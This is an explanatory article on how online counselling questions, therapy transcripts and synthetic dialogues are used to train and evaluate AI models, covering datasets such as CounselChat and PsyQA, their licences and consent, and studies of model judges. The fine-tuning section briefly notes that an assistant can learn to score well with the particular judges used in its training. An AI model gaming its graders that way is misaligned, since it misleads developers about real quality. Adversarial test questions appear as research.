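# Online counselling questions and therapy transcripts as data for AI research

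## What counselling data are and how real the client in them is

Counselling data are written records of people asking for help with their own troubles, usually with the replies they got. Some come from public websites where anyone can ask a therapist or other users a question, and others come from crisis lines and recorded therapy sessions. AI researchers use these records to build and test language models, the programs behind chatbots, for tasks such as answering a person in distress or grading a therapist's technique. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of AI dialogue systems for emotional support, of which nine dated from 2020 and 62 from 2023.

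A person who writes or speaks about their own trouble is called a help-seeker, or a client when a counsellor is treating them. The two main kinds of record are question-and-answer pairs, which contain one posted question and one written reply, and session transcripts, which are written records of a whole counselling conversation, typed or spoken. Open transcripts of real sessions are scarce, so in many datasets a colleague, a trainee or a language model plays the client.

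### Why developers want the help-seeker's own words

People in distress often do not use the words engineers would look for. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, collected what teenagers at raised risk of suicide typed on their own phones. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of them and found 749 about suicide, fewer than one in 200. The team then compared ways of finding those entries automatically. A word list adapted to teenagers' slang, abbreviations and spellings scored 0.68 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a method catches with the share of its flagged entries that are correct. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.51. Two older word lists, one for a crisis text line and one for online therapy, did worse than both because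 they had been fitted to other people writing in another setting. A newer model might well beat all of these methods.

Alarming words can also be harmless. Of the entries that staff in one group of the study confirmed as suicide-related, about a fifth were jokes or exaggeration. Only about one in seven seriously expressed the writer's own active and current suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

Real conversations can include language that only one person uses. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs several of the team. One user had a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close it was. When later messages contained only the code, an automatic risk classifier missed them, though the chatbot's own model recognised the code and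 offered crisis resources. A researcher writing test messages would be unlikely to think of such a code.

Models have had trouble with indirect language more generally. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models from early 2025 could handle explicit suicidal statements but struggled with hints. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* similarly reports that chatbots in simulation studies often missed risk that was ambiguous or spread over several messages.

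Style matters even when the facts stay the same. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) altered the gender, language style or format of short patient cases and asked models and clinicians whether the patient could manage at home, should see a doctor or needed further resources. Changes in gender and style affected the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'. The cases were medical, but a counselling model has less information besides wording. Some phrases also have no clinical equivalent. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025) gives the example of the Nepali phrase *man dukheko* (pain of the heart-mind), which loses its spiritual, social and bodily senses when classified as depression.

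### A scale from the treated client to the invented one

The table below puts the main kinds of data in order, from a client in treatment to a client who never existed.

| Kind of data | Whose trouble is it? | Who chose the client's words? |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | A client's | The client, talking or typing to a counsellor |
| Public question | The poster's, as far as anyone can tell | The poster, writing once to a stranger |
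| Peer-support post | The poster's, as far as anyone can tell | The poster, writing to people with similar troubles |
| Performed session | Nobody's: the session is a teaching demonstration | An actor or colleague, sometimes with a script |
| Role-play session | Usually nobody's, or a case description's | A counsellor, trainee or other person playing the client |
| Reconstructed dialogue | A real client's | A language model, for some or all of the words |
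| Synthetic dialogue | Nobody's, or a real post's or case report's | A language model |

The ranking depends on whether the trouble is the speaker's own and whether a person chose the words, and some data meet only one of these criteria. A reconstructed dialogue is based on a real client but ranks near the bottom because the model's wording has replaced the client's. Someone who only wanted to know which problems people bring to counselling could reasonably rank it above a performed session.

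The client is most real in records of actual therapy, such as the 420 transcripts that *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used to test whether models can grade therapists. The clients had psychotic illnesses and were attending sessions in one of two treatment trials. The client is less real in role-plays, such as those recorded for *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026). Social-work students picked a case study and played the client in 64 typed chats, using their own words to describe problems that were not their own.

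Transcripts of sessions with real clients can still be inaccurate. *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* (Mor Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues, 2025) used 22,337 automatically transcribed recordings from American behavioural health programmes. Raters read a random sample of 100 and found faults in 36: unreadable passages, lines credited to the wrong speaker, and recordings that were too short or were not sessions. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* compared machine and human transcripts of 342 German therapy sessions and found an average word error rate of about 27%, counting wrong, missing and extra words.

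Published labels are not a reliable guide to how real a dataset's clients are. AnnoMI is a set of 133 transcripts of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons for change. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its sessions as professional performances and classes them as "semi-real". *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls them demonstration dialogues in its text but lists them as having "real clients" in its table. The two papers also disagree about ESConv, a set of 1,300 typed chats in which a trained supporter helps someone with an emotional difficulty. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* uses it as its main example of real human conversation, while *AROMA* describes it as role-play between crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. PsyDial, a Chinese dataset, combines turns from real counsellors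 with client turns written by a model. *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) lists it under "human" data, though it also points out who wrote the client turns. Anyone choosing a dataset therefore has to check how its makers obtained the client's words.

### One trouble in four versions

The following example is invented. A man's brother died in March. Since then he has sat in his parked car after work, sometimes for an hour, before going into the house. On a public counselling site he might write:

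> Is it normal to sit in your car for an hour before you go inside? I've done it since my brother passed in March. My wife thinks I'm working late. Nothing is wrong at home, I just can't go in. How do I make myself stop?

He has had time to compose this. He asks a question because the site invites one, and he supplies the background because his reader knows nothing about him. Whatever he typed and deleted is gone, and the therapist who answers cannot ask him anything back. In a session, some weeks into counselling, the same trouble might sound like this:

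> Yeah, no, it's, um. I'm still doing the car thing. Not every night. (Pause.) Most nights. I just sit there. It's fine, it's not like I'm... it's fine. His jacket's still in the back, so.

The background is gone, and a reader without the earlier sessions would not know whose jacket it is. Instead, the client makes a correction ("most nights"), offers a reassurance that nobody asked for, and breaks off a sentence. The unfinished sentence may be harmless or the most important thing in the hour, and a counsellor would probably go back to it.

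Such details are easily lost before any model rewrites the text. Linguists call pauses, fillers, repetitions and restarts disfluencies, and *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that transcription software is often designed to omit them to make the text more readable. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* found that software wrote "going to" where a human transcriber had heard "gonna". Some teams remove disfluencies deliberately. For *CandorMD* (2026), a system that trains clinicians to admit medical errors, the developers used the language model Claude to do this, and it turned a speaker's three attempts at a sentence about the wrong medication into one fluent statement.

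A model with instructions to paraphrase the man's words, perhaps to protect his privacy, might go further:

> I am still sitting in my car most evenings before I go into the house. I tell myself that it is fine, but I think I am avoiding my family because I have not processed my brother's death.

The jacket and the broken-off sentence have gone. The avoidance, the cause and the insight are new, and he said none of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models*, a survey of AI in psychology, observe that a person who withdraws from company may be depressed, grieving or following a cultural norm about solitude. The paraphrase has chosen among the possibilities on his behalf. Last, a synthetic client built from a one-line profile might open the conversation so:

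> Hello, thank you for seeing me. Since my brother passed away six months ago I've been struggling with grief and anxiety. I isolate myself in my car after work, which is putting a strain on my marriage. I'd like to learn some coping strategies so that I can reconnect with my wife.

The client here gives a diagnosis, its consequences and a treatment goal at the start, which leaves the counsellor little to find out. Qi and Inaba found the same pattern across synthetic datasets, and Rudolph and colleagues found that an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, disclosed problems sooner than the students did. But much of the appeal of synthetic clients is that there is no real person to recognise or embarrass.

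### Fine-tuning, benchmarks and model judges

Developers use counselling text to train and test models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, specialised dataset. It adjusts the model's internal settings so that the model becomes more likely to produce text like the examples in that dataset. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs and scoring rules for comparing models. A model judge is a language model that scores another model's answers, usually because human raters would take too long or cost too much.

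Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used all of these in one experiment. They trained assistants through practice conversations with a simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had typed to chatbots. Model judges scored each practice conversation from 0 to 10, and the training pushed the assistant towards higher scores. The team then tested the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist. They used different judges for this test because an assistant can learn to score well with the particular judges used in its training.

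Finally, 283 people tried the assistants. They preferred the one that had practised with the role-playing model to the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58% of the time. The gain is modest, and the tasks were everyday ones, not counselling. But the two trained assistants differed only in the simulator they practised with, so the result is fairly direct evidence that real people's wording is useful in training.

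Benchmark inputs can be real, invented or anything in between. Rosellini and Mueller (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, wrote 840 prompts by hand, covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, and measured how often eight models pointed the user to human help. Writing the prompts let them vary symptom and severity systematically, but it also means that every disclosure is a researcher's idea of what a user would say. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) lists benchmarks of both kinds, including PsyCrisisBench, which draws on crisis-hotline transcripts, and VERA-MH, which relies on invented personas.

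Tests with simulated users can overstate how well a system works with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that assistants in customer-service tasks succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, who volunteered all the relevant information and never lost patience. However, real data on the most serious subjects are scarce. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7% of the queries in the health benchmarks it examined. Of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts, 62 came from forum posts.

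A model judge's ratings need to be checked against human ratings. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared VERA-MH's automatic safety ratings with clinicians' ratings and concluded that the automatic ones were reliable. In the Ash study, clinicians who could not see the judge's verdicts read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that touched on suicide or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others. Because six cases are very few, Stamatis and colleagues calculated that the judge's true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

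### Licence and consent

A dataset of help-seekers' words needs both a licence and consent, which often come from different people. The copyright holder, who may be the writer, a publisher or a website, grants the licence, which sets out whether others may copy, change, share or sell the text. The help-seeker consents to a particular use after learning what it is. Either permission can exist without the other. A researcher can attach an open licence to a file of forum posts whose writers have never heard of the project, and a client can agree to research on a session that the clinic does not release.

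Most AI research on counselling text is secondary use, meaning that the data are used for a purpose other than the one they were given for. The man in the car, for example, wanted advice. Mor Naim and colleagues studied recordings from Eleos Health, a platform that helps therapists write their notes. Clients and therapists had consented to the company's own secondary research on de-identified sessions and could opt out of having their sessions processed. Separately, an ethics board declared the study exempt from review under an American rule for secondary research on data that cannot be traced to individuals. As worded, the consent would not obviously cover an outside firm that wanted to use the transcripts to train a chatbot for sale.

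De-identification is the removal of names and other details that point to a person. It lowers the chance of re-identification, which means working out who someone in the data is, but it does not provide the missing consent. It can also remove useful content. A colleague or neighbour might recognise the invented man from the month of the death and the hour in the car, but without those details his question would contain very little information.

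Privacy laws also make therapy dialogues hard to obtain. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) names the main ones: HIPAA in the United States, the GDPR in the European Union and PIPL in China. Many holders of clinical data therefore keep it private or release it only on request, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 89 such collections. Outsiders who do get access often have to sign a data use agreement, a contract that sets who may use a dataset and for what.

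### Five questions for any dataset

These differences come down to five questions that a user can put to each dataset.

1. What does it contain? The answer includes its place on the scale, its size, and whether anyone has cleaned, translated or rewritten the client's words.
2. How did its makers collect it? Copying posts from a website, recording sessions in a clinic and paying people to chat give very different clients, even when the files look alike.
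3. What do the licence and any data use agreement allow, and what did the help-seekers themselves agree to?
4. Whose language is it? Mandal and colleagues warn that people who post on social media may not resemble people with a diagnosis. The Ash conversations came only from users who had chosen to share their data, and those users may differ from the rest in distress or in trust.
5. What have researchers used it for, and does the client in it suit that use? A set of forum questions may teach a model what people worry about and still be no test of whether it notices a sentence that someone could not finish.

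## CounselChat: therapists' public answers to anonymous questions

CounselChat is a website where therapists publicly answer questions from anonymous visitors. In 2020 Nicolas Bertagnolli released a dataset of these question-and-answer pairs. Researchers still use it because therapists cannot publish what their own clients tell them, and forums such as Reddit rarely show whether the person replying has any training.

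The therapists had a commercial reason to take part. CounselChat described a plug-in that would display therapists' public answers on their own websites. It pointed out that prospective clients struggle to see how a therapist could help them because therapy is confidential. Public answers would let therapists demonstrate their expertise and, in its words, "build your niche". Therapists on CounselChat were therefore writing for future clients as well as for the person who asked.

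Each row of the dataset holds one answer. Bertagnolli's dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the other fields: the question's title, text, topic and web link; the therapist's name, specialty and profile link; and the number of upvotes from readers. No answer has more than 12 upvotes. The file also has page views, which range from 1 to about 16,700. Question numbers run from 0 to 939, so there are at most 940 questions, some with about twenty answers.

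The therapists appear by name, but the askers are anonymous, so nobody can ask them whether an answer helped or whether they mind being in a dataset. Some askers also wrote about other people in recognisable detail. One describes marrying a therapist who left once her immigration status was secure, and the therapist could presumably recognise herself.

### Personal troubles and general questions

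Some of the questions come from people in no evident distress. One reads, in full, "Does counseling really do anything that can help people?" and another, "How does a person start the counseling process?" Each has about twenty rows of answers, which vary widely in quality. Several therapists explain how to find a counsellor and what to ask in a first phone call. One recommends the staff of their own practice, and another only offers congratulations, in nine words. A reply that begins "Honestly, don't" comes from a self-described natural-health coach, although Bertagnolli's card says licensed clinicians wrote the answers.

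*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 CounselChat questions, five from each of 20 topics, and published keywords for each question. Judging by the keywords, roughly one in ten is a general question about therapy or the profession, such as what skills a good counsellor needs. Most of the others describe a personal difficulty, though the asker is often worried about someone else, such as a father who drinks, a daughter under stress or a new husband who talks to himself.

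The share in the whole dataset may differ, because the team took the same number of questions from every topic. General questions can also fill more of the file than their number suggests, because any therapist can answer them without knowing the asker. A developer who fine-tunes a model on every question-answer pair will show it the same general question twenty times. Leaving out the topic "counseling-fundamentals" would remove many of these questions, if the developer's copy still has a topic column.

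### Copies and their licences

Many developers find CounselChat through a copy. The best known is Amod's *mental_health_counseling_conversations*, a Hugging Face dataset of about 3,500 pairs. It has only two columns, for the question and the answer, so it omits the topics, the votes and the therapists' names. Omitting the names makes therapists harder to trace, but it also leaves users no way to credit them or check their qualifications.

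The card for this copy gives the source as "two online counseling and therapy platforms" without naming them. A user titled the page's first discussion thread "Data source". One version of the card uses the same phrase and cites Bertagnolli's article, so CounselChat is almost certainly one of the two. That version lists the licence as "unknown". By June 2024 Amod's page listed it as "openrail", a name for licences that allow free reuse but forbid certain harmful uses.

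Other uploaders often labelled the licence differently or gave none. The card for loaiabdalslam's *counselchat* contains the word "openrail" but no description. Only the upload note, "Upload counsel-chat Dataset", indicates where the data came from. The page for andreshere's *counsel_chat* shows no licence in its header. On Kaggle, another data-sharing site, a re-upload called *Amod Mental Health Counseling Conversations* credits Amod but carries the label CC0, by which an owner gives up all rights. Li and colleagues call CounselChat "MIT-licensed", which would allow almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays attached.

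These labels cannot all be right for what is largely the same text. Uploaders cannot license rights they do not hold, and the therapist initially holds the rights to an answer, subject to the website's terms. A company that trained a commercial model on the CC0 copy would be relying on a licence that the uploader may not have had the right to grant. It would do better to start from Bertagnolli's release and the website's terms. Even a valid licence would not mean that the people who asked the questions had consented to this use, since they posted to get advice.

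### Counsellors and Reddit peers

Researchers early on used CounselChat as a professional standard for judging amateurs. Developers of supportive chatbots had been collecting conversations from Reddit because they had so few from trained counsellors. In *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, Welivita and Pu (2022) examined how closely the peers' replies resembled those of counsellors on CounselChat. Their dataset has about 17,000 responses from the two groups, with labels adapted from the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, a scheme for assessing how closely a counsellor follows motivational interviewing. The code separates helpful behaviour, such as reflecting back what a client has said, from unhelpful behaviour, such as confronting the client.

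The scheme only partly suits this material because it was designed for live sessions, where a counsellor can ask permission before advising and wait for the answer. A therapist who writes one public reply has to advise straight away or not at all. Professional status is also a weak guarantee of quality on CounselChat, as the replies to the two general questions show. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the websites as much as from the training.

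### Four answers to each question

Li and colleagues used CounselChat to compare therapists with language models. They first posted the study in 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They drew 100 questions from the 20 topics with the most questions, leaving out a few topics they considered sensitive, including sexuality and religion. Within each topic, they favoured questions whose answers had the most upvotes, and they excluded posts of more than 500 words. For each question, they used the most upvoted therapist's answer of 250 words or fewer. All the posts dated from before 2022, so the therapists wrote their answers without ChatGPT.

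OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, answered the same questions. The team told each model to act as a professional therapist and write a single reply, and regenerated any reply that ran over 250 words. Specialised medical models had done so badly in a pilot that the team left them out. One of them, Meditron-70B, produced a passage about parathyroid surgery when asked how to cope with never being good enough.

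The team recruited 100 American mental-health professionals through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and checked their credentials. Most were licensed, and some were still in supervised training. Each professional rated all four answers to five questions, without knowing who had written them or that any came from a model. Each of the 400 answers was rated by five professionals, for a total of 2,000 evaluations.

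The raters scored the answers for overall quality, empathy, specificity (how well the answer fits the question), factual consistency and toxicity, which here includes dismissive or stigmatising language. They also noted whether the answer contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

| Who wrote the answer | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Medical advice (share of "yes") | Factual consistency (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) |
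|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 14% | 3.70 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 7% | 3.53 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 8% | 3.52 | 1.64 |
| Therapists on CounselChat | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 17% | 2.92 | 2.56 |

The therapists came last on every measure, and Llama 3.3 did best on all but medical advice. However, the therapists did not differ significantly from Gemini on empathy, or from GPT-4 or Gemini on specificity.

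The medical-advice column needs particular care. GPT-4 sometimes recommended types of medication, including a common class of antidepressants, which is clearly medical advice. But raters also objected when an answer merely suggested cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, as many self-help books do. Ratings also varied with the rater's experience. On a set of 64 answers assessed by raters of all experience levels, those with one to three years in practice said "yes" 19% of the time, compared with 2% for those with five to ten years. Raters seldom marked the same sentences either. Of the 188 Llama 3.3 sentences that at least one rater marked as medical advice, two or more raters agreed on only 18.

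### Did the models beat the therapists?

The study is good evidence for the narrow claim that professionals would, on average, rate a reply from Llama 3.3 above the one short reply a person would otherwise get by posting a question on a public site. The difference of 1.69 points in overall quality is large. Some of the therapists' faults were also unrelated to the format. The most common complaint about their low-rated answers was that the writer had generalised or made assumptions, and more than a third of those answers drew complaints about tone. At least two raters agreed that 82 of the therapists' sentences were toxic, compared with five of Llama 3.3's.

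It is much weaker evidence about therapists in general. These therapists were writing unpaid, partly to advertise, and did not know that anyone would mark their answers, whereas the models' instructions matched the test. Choosing the most upvoted answer was also a limited way to find the therapists' best work, because so few people voted. The question about whether counselling helps people, which seems to be one of the 100, has five answers tied for first place with one vote each. The team broke such ties at random.

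The main limitation is that a short public answer is not a course of therapy. A therapist answering the man in the parked car on CounselChat could not find out the next week whether the advice had worked and try something else, as they could if they were treating him. The ratings also come from outside readers, and neither the askers nor anyone in their position said which answer they would have wanted. The study did not measure whether any answer made a person feel or cope better.

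### Model judges and the same answers

Li and colleagues also tested whether model judges could replace the professionals. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, scored the same answers on the same scales. Most scored the answers far too generously, especially the therapists' answers. The professionals gave the therapists' answers an overall average of 2.60, while the nine judges' averages ranged from 3.17 to 4.60. On toxicity, the professionals' average for the therapists was 2.56, and no judge's average was above 1.05.

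The judges were better at picking a winner. All nine ranked Llama 3.3's answers best, as the professionals did. Li and colleagues argue that the rest of the judges' ranking was poor. Their main example is that every judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4, while the professionals ranked Gemini last among the models. This is weak evidence, because the professionals' average scores were 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4, a difference well within chance.

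In a harder test, the team asked each judge to copy out any sentence that was toxic, factually wrong or improper medical advice, and compared the results with sentences that at least two professionals had marked. Seven of the nine judges found none of the 111 toxic sentences. GPT-3.5 found three and GPT-5 found one.

Gemini 1.5 Pro found 46 of the 75 factual errors in the therapists' answers but none of the 27 in the models' answers. A developer who used it to compare a chatbot with human counsellors would get a result biased towards the chatbot. Other percentages in this part of the study are based on very few cases. For example, the best judges caught 37.5% of the improper medical advice in GPT-4's answers, or three of eight sentences.

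### Questions written to make models fail

The second half of CounselBench replaces real help-seekers' questions with 120 that ten of the professionals wrote to sound like a patient's. Each was meant to trigger one of six faults in a model's answer: naming a medication, suggesting a therapy technique, speculating about symptoms, being judgmental, being apathetic or making unsupported assumptions. Nine models answered each question once, and five other professionals checked the 1,080 answers for the targeted fault.

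The faults varied a good deal between models. GPT-3.5's answers were apathetic in 70% of responses to questions designed to elicit apathy. GPT-5, the newest of the nine models but now superseded, gave answers that were rarely apathetic or judgmental and contained fewer unsupported assumptions than the others. But it suggested therapy techniques in 85% of the relevant answers and named medication in 47%, while no other model named medication in more than 10%. Some readers may find it helpful for a chatbot to mention cognitive behavioural therapy, but naming medication is harder to excuse. Each percentage is based on about 20 answers, so small differences between models mean little.

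Models did not do well as judges here either, even when given a definition and an example of each fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the eight tested, had an F1 score of 0.50 out of 1. Only one professional checked each answer, so some of the gap between the models and the professionals may be ordinary disagreement, which the professionals also had among themselves over medical advice.

The clinicians' questions are useful for finding weaknesses because clinicians can target a fault that real askers might trigger only occasionally. For the same reason, the failure rates don't measure how often a model would fail with ordinary CounselChat users.

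### A larger test of model judges

CounselChat is also one of three sources for MentalBench-100k, a much bigger collection that Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) present in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* They took 10,000 single exchanges and added nine replies from models to each original reply. They call the exchanges authentic, but CounselChat is the only source in which no language model had reworked the client's words. The second source, Psych8k, consists of counselling sessions that a version of GPT-4 had rephrased. Badawi and colleagues describe the third, MentalChat16K, as clinicians talking with young people, but its makers say that its real sessions were with caregivers of patients in palliative or hospice care.

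The nine models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, two small Qwen models and two small DeepSeek models, all since superseded. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies to 1,000 of the exchanges on seven qualities. Each exchange had ten replies, making 70,000 ratings in total, so the second dataset is called MentalAlign-70k. The models' average ratings ranged from 3.64 out of 5 for Qwen-3-4B to 4.76 for GPT-4o. Badawi and colleagues do not report an average for the original human replies, so the study does not show whether the models did better than people.

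Its main purpose was to check four model judges: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge can go wrong in two ways. It may put the models in the wrong order, or it may get the order right and score everyone too high. Badawi and colleagues separated the two problems with a pair of intraclass correlations, statistics that are close to 1 when raters agree. The first, for consistency, ignores a constant difference between the raters:

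ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

The second, for absolute agreement, penalises it:

ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) / n)

MSR reflects how much the models' average scores differ, MSC how much the raters' averages differ, and MSE the remaining disagreement. k is the number of raters, here two because the experts are counted as one rater alongside the judge, and n is the number of models, here nine. For Claude's ratings of empathy, MSR was 0.423, MSC 1.846 and MSE 0.021, which gives about 0.91 for consistency and 0.47 for absolute agreement. Claude ranked the models on empathy much as the experts did, but its scores were on average 0.64 points higher.

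The table shows the range across the four judges. Positive numbers in the last column mean a judge was more generous than the experts.

| Quality | Consistency with experts | Average difference from experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
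| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

Judges were most reliable on guidance and informativeness. Their consistency on empathy looks almost as good, but the estimate is very uncertain because there were only nine models to rank. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

Badawi and colleagues conclude from the low correlations for safety that judges cannot yet assess it without human oversight. The advice is sensible, but the correlations support it less than they seem to. The experts gave every model a safety average between 4.46 and 4.96, and a correlation of this kind tends to be low when scores differ so little. A proper test would need more replies that the experts considered dangerous.

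The correlations also describe averages over 1,000 exchanges, which smooth out a judge's mistakes on individual replies. Claude's empathy rating for a single reply typically differed from the experts' by about 1.1 points on the five-point scale. An error of that size may be acceptable for choosing between two models, but not for deciding whether a particular reply is fit to send.

Other studies are more encouraging about judges. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark of longer support conversations with simulated patients, found that its judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), judges from three companies scored 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations and produced nearly identical rankings. But agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. In CounselBench, the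 judges were almost unanimous that nothing was toxic.

Training a model on expert ratings seems to help it rate empathy as experts do. For *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic, the developers trained a small general model on expert judgements. It gave the same empathy score as the experts 22.5% of the time before training and 72.5% after. They tested it only on cases where three experts had all given the same score, which are probably the easier ones.

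## PsyQA: Chinese help-seeking posts and the dialogues made from them

PsyQA is a Chinese dataset of 22,346 questions about personal problems and 56,063 long answers. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2021) copied them from the public question column of Yixinli, a mental-health platform that had about 22 million users at the time. As on CounselChat, each answer is a single written reply to a stranger. Other teams have since used language models to turn the posts into whole conversations, in which the client's problem comes from a real person but a model wrote most of the client's words.

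### Who asks and who answers

An anonymous user of Yixinli writes a title and a longer description, then picks a broad topic and one to three subtopics. Descriptions average about 169 Chinese characters and answers about 525. Self-growth is the most common topic, with 19% of questions. Emotions, love problems and relationships each account for 13 or 14%, and careers for less than 4%.

Counsellors with a state certificate wrote 8% of the answers and volunteers hired by Yixinli wrote 35%. More than half therefore came from people in neither group, although Sun and colleagues say that the answers come mostly from trained volunteers or professional counsellors. The answerers did have practice, having answered over 250 questions each on average. In their ethics section, Sun and colleagues describe the site as a mutual-help forum whose answerers are less professional than counsellors but more so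 than ordinary people, which seems about right.

The team used automatic rules to remove personal information, emojis, links and advertisements, and kept only answers longer than 100 characters. It also dropped questions whose keywords marked them as popular science or news, such as requests to explain a psychological term, so PsyQA should contain fewer general questions than CounselChat. Yixinli's staff had already blocked posts they considered unsafe, so people in crisis are probably under-represented.

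### How the answers are built

To study how people write such answers, Sun and colleagues took the most upvoted answer to each of 4,012 questions. Nine trained workers labelled passages with one of six strategies, which the team had adapted from psychologist Clara Hill's textbook model of helping skills.

| Strategy | What the answerer does | Passages | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
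| Interpretation | Suggests a meaning or cause the poster had not stated | 9,393 | 128 |
| Direct guidance | Suggests what the poster should do | 7,777 | 88 |
| Approval and reassurance | Comforts or encourages | 3,099 | 22 |
| Restatement | Rephrases the poster's problem | 2,636 | 55 |
| Information | Gives facts, opinions or resources | 968 | 112 |
| Self-disclosure | Tells something about the answerer's own life | 728 | 130 |

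Two graduate students in clinical psychology checked the labels on 200 answers, and both accepted 88% of them. Interpretation had the lowest agreement, at 82%.

Answerers tend to restate the problem early, give advice late, and offer comfort at the beginning and end. The most common opening sequence has five steps: reassurance, interpretation, guidance, interpretation, guidance. Sun and colleagues conclude that most answerers follow particular patterns, but even this sequence accounts for only 5.6% of the answers. The team labelled only the most upvoted answers, so the results are more representative of answers that readers liked than of those a typical poster received.

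The list has no category for asking a question, which makes sense for a single reply. Anyone turning these answers into a conversation therefore has to invent both the counsellor's questions and the client's replies.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write answers. Psychology graduates rated the helpfulness of its answers at 1.30 out of 3, compared with 2.47 for the human answers. The model's rating was 1.45 when its training text included the strategy labels, so the labels seemed to help a little. The model had 82 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the gap between its answers and the human ones is weak evidence of how well a chatbot could do now.

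### Access by signed agreement

Yixinli authorised the dataset in a letter to Sun and colleagues. Anyone can download a small sample, but to get the full set, researchers must complete and sign a user agreement with Yixinli and the team. They email it to the team, which reviews it and then sends a download link. The agreement limits the data to researchers who accept ethical guidelines, including a ban on contacting posters or trying to identify them.

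An ethics committee at Tsinghua University approved the study. The paper says that posters knew their posts would be public, but it doesn't say that they agreed to their use in research. A Hugging Face repository also called *PsyQA* (2022) carries the permissive MIT licence. Its first upload came from an account called "siyangliu", which matches the name of one of PsyQA's authors. A developer would still be safer relying on the signed agreement, because the team says it will share Yixinli's posts on those terms.

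### How one post becomes a conversation

SmileChat consists of 55,165 conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote from PsyQA's question-and-answer pairs. Qiu, He and colleagues (*SMILE*, 2023) wanted multi-turn training data but could not publish large numbers of private sessions. They also doubted that paid workers could convincingly imitate people with a mental disorder.

Suppose the man who sits in his parked car had posted his question on Yixinli and a volunteer had written the following reply. Both the man and the reply are invented.

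> Thread starter, a hug for you. Losing a brother is a terrible blow. Perhaps you and your wife don't talk much, so the grief has nowhere to go. Try telling her about the car, and see a counsellor if it continues.

The pair would then go through five steps.

1. **Cleaning the wording.** A program replaces "thread starter" with "you", since nobody says it in conversation. The team also deleted by hand any snippet containing the Chinese word for "hug", to stop chatbots from acting too human. In PsyQA this is the word most typical of reassurance, so some of the warmth goes too.
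2. **Cutting long pairs.** Anything beyond 1,800 characters goes. This affected 757 pairs, which probably lost some of the advice at the end. The man's pair is short enough to stay whole.
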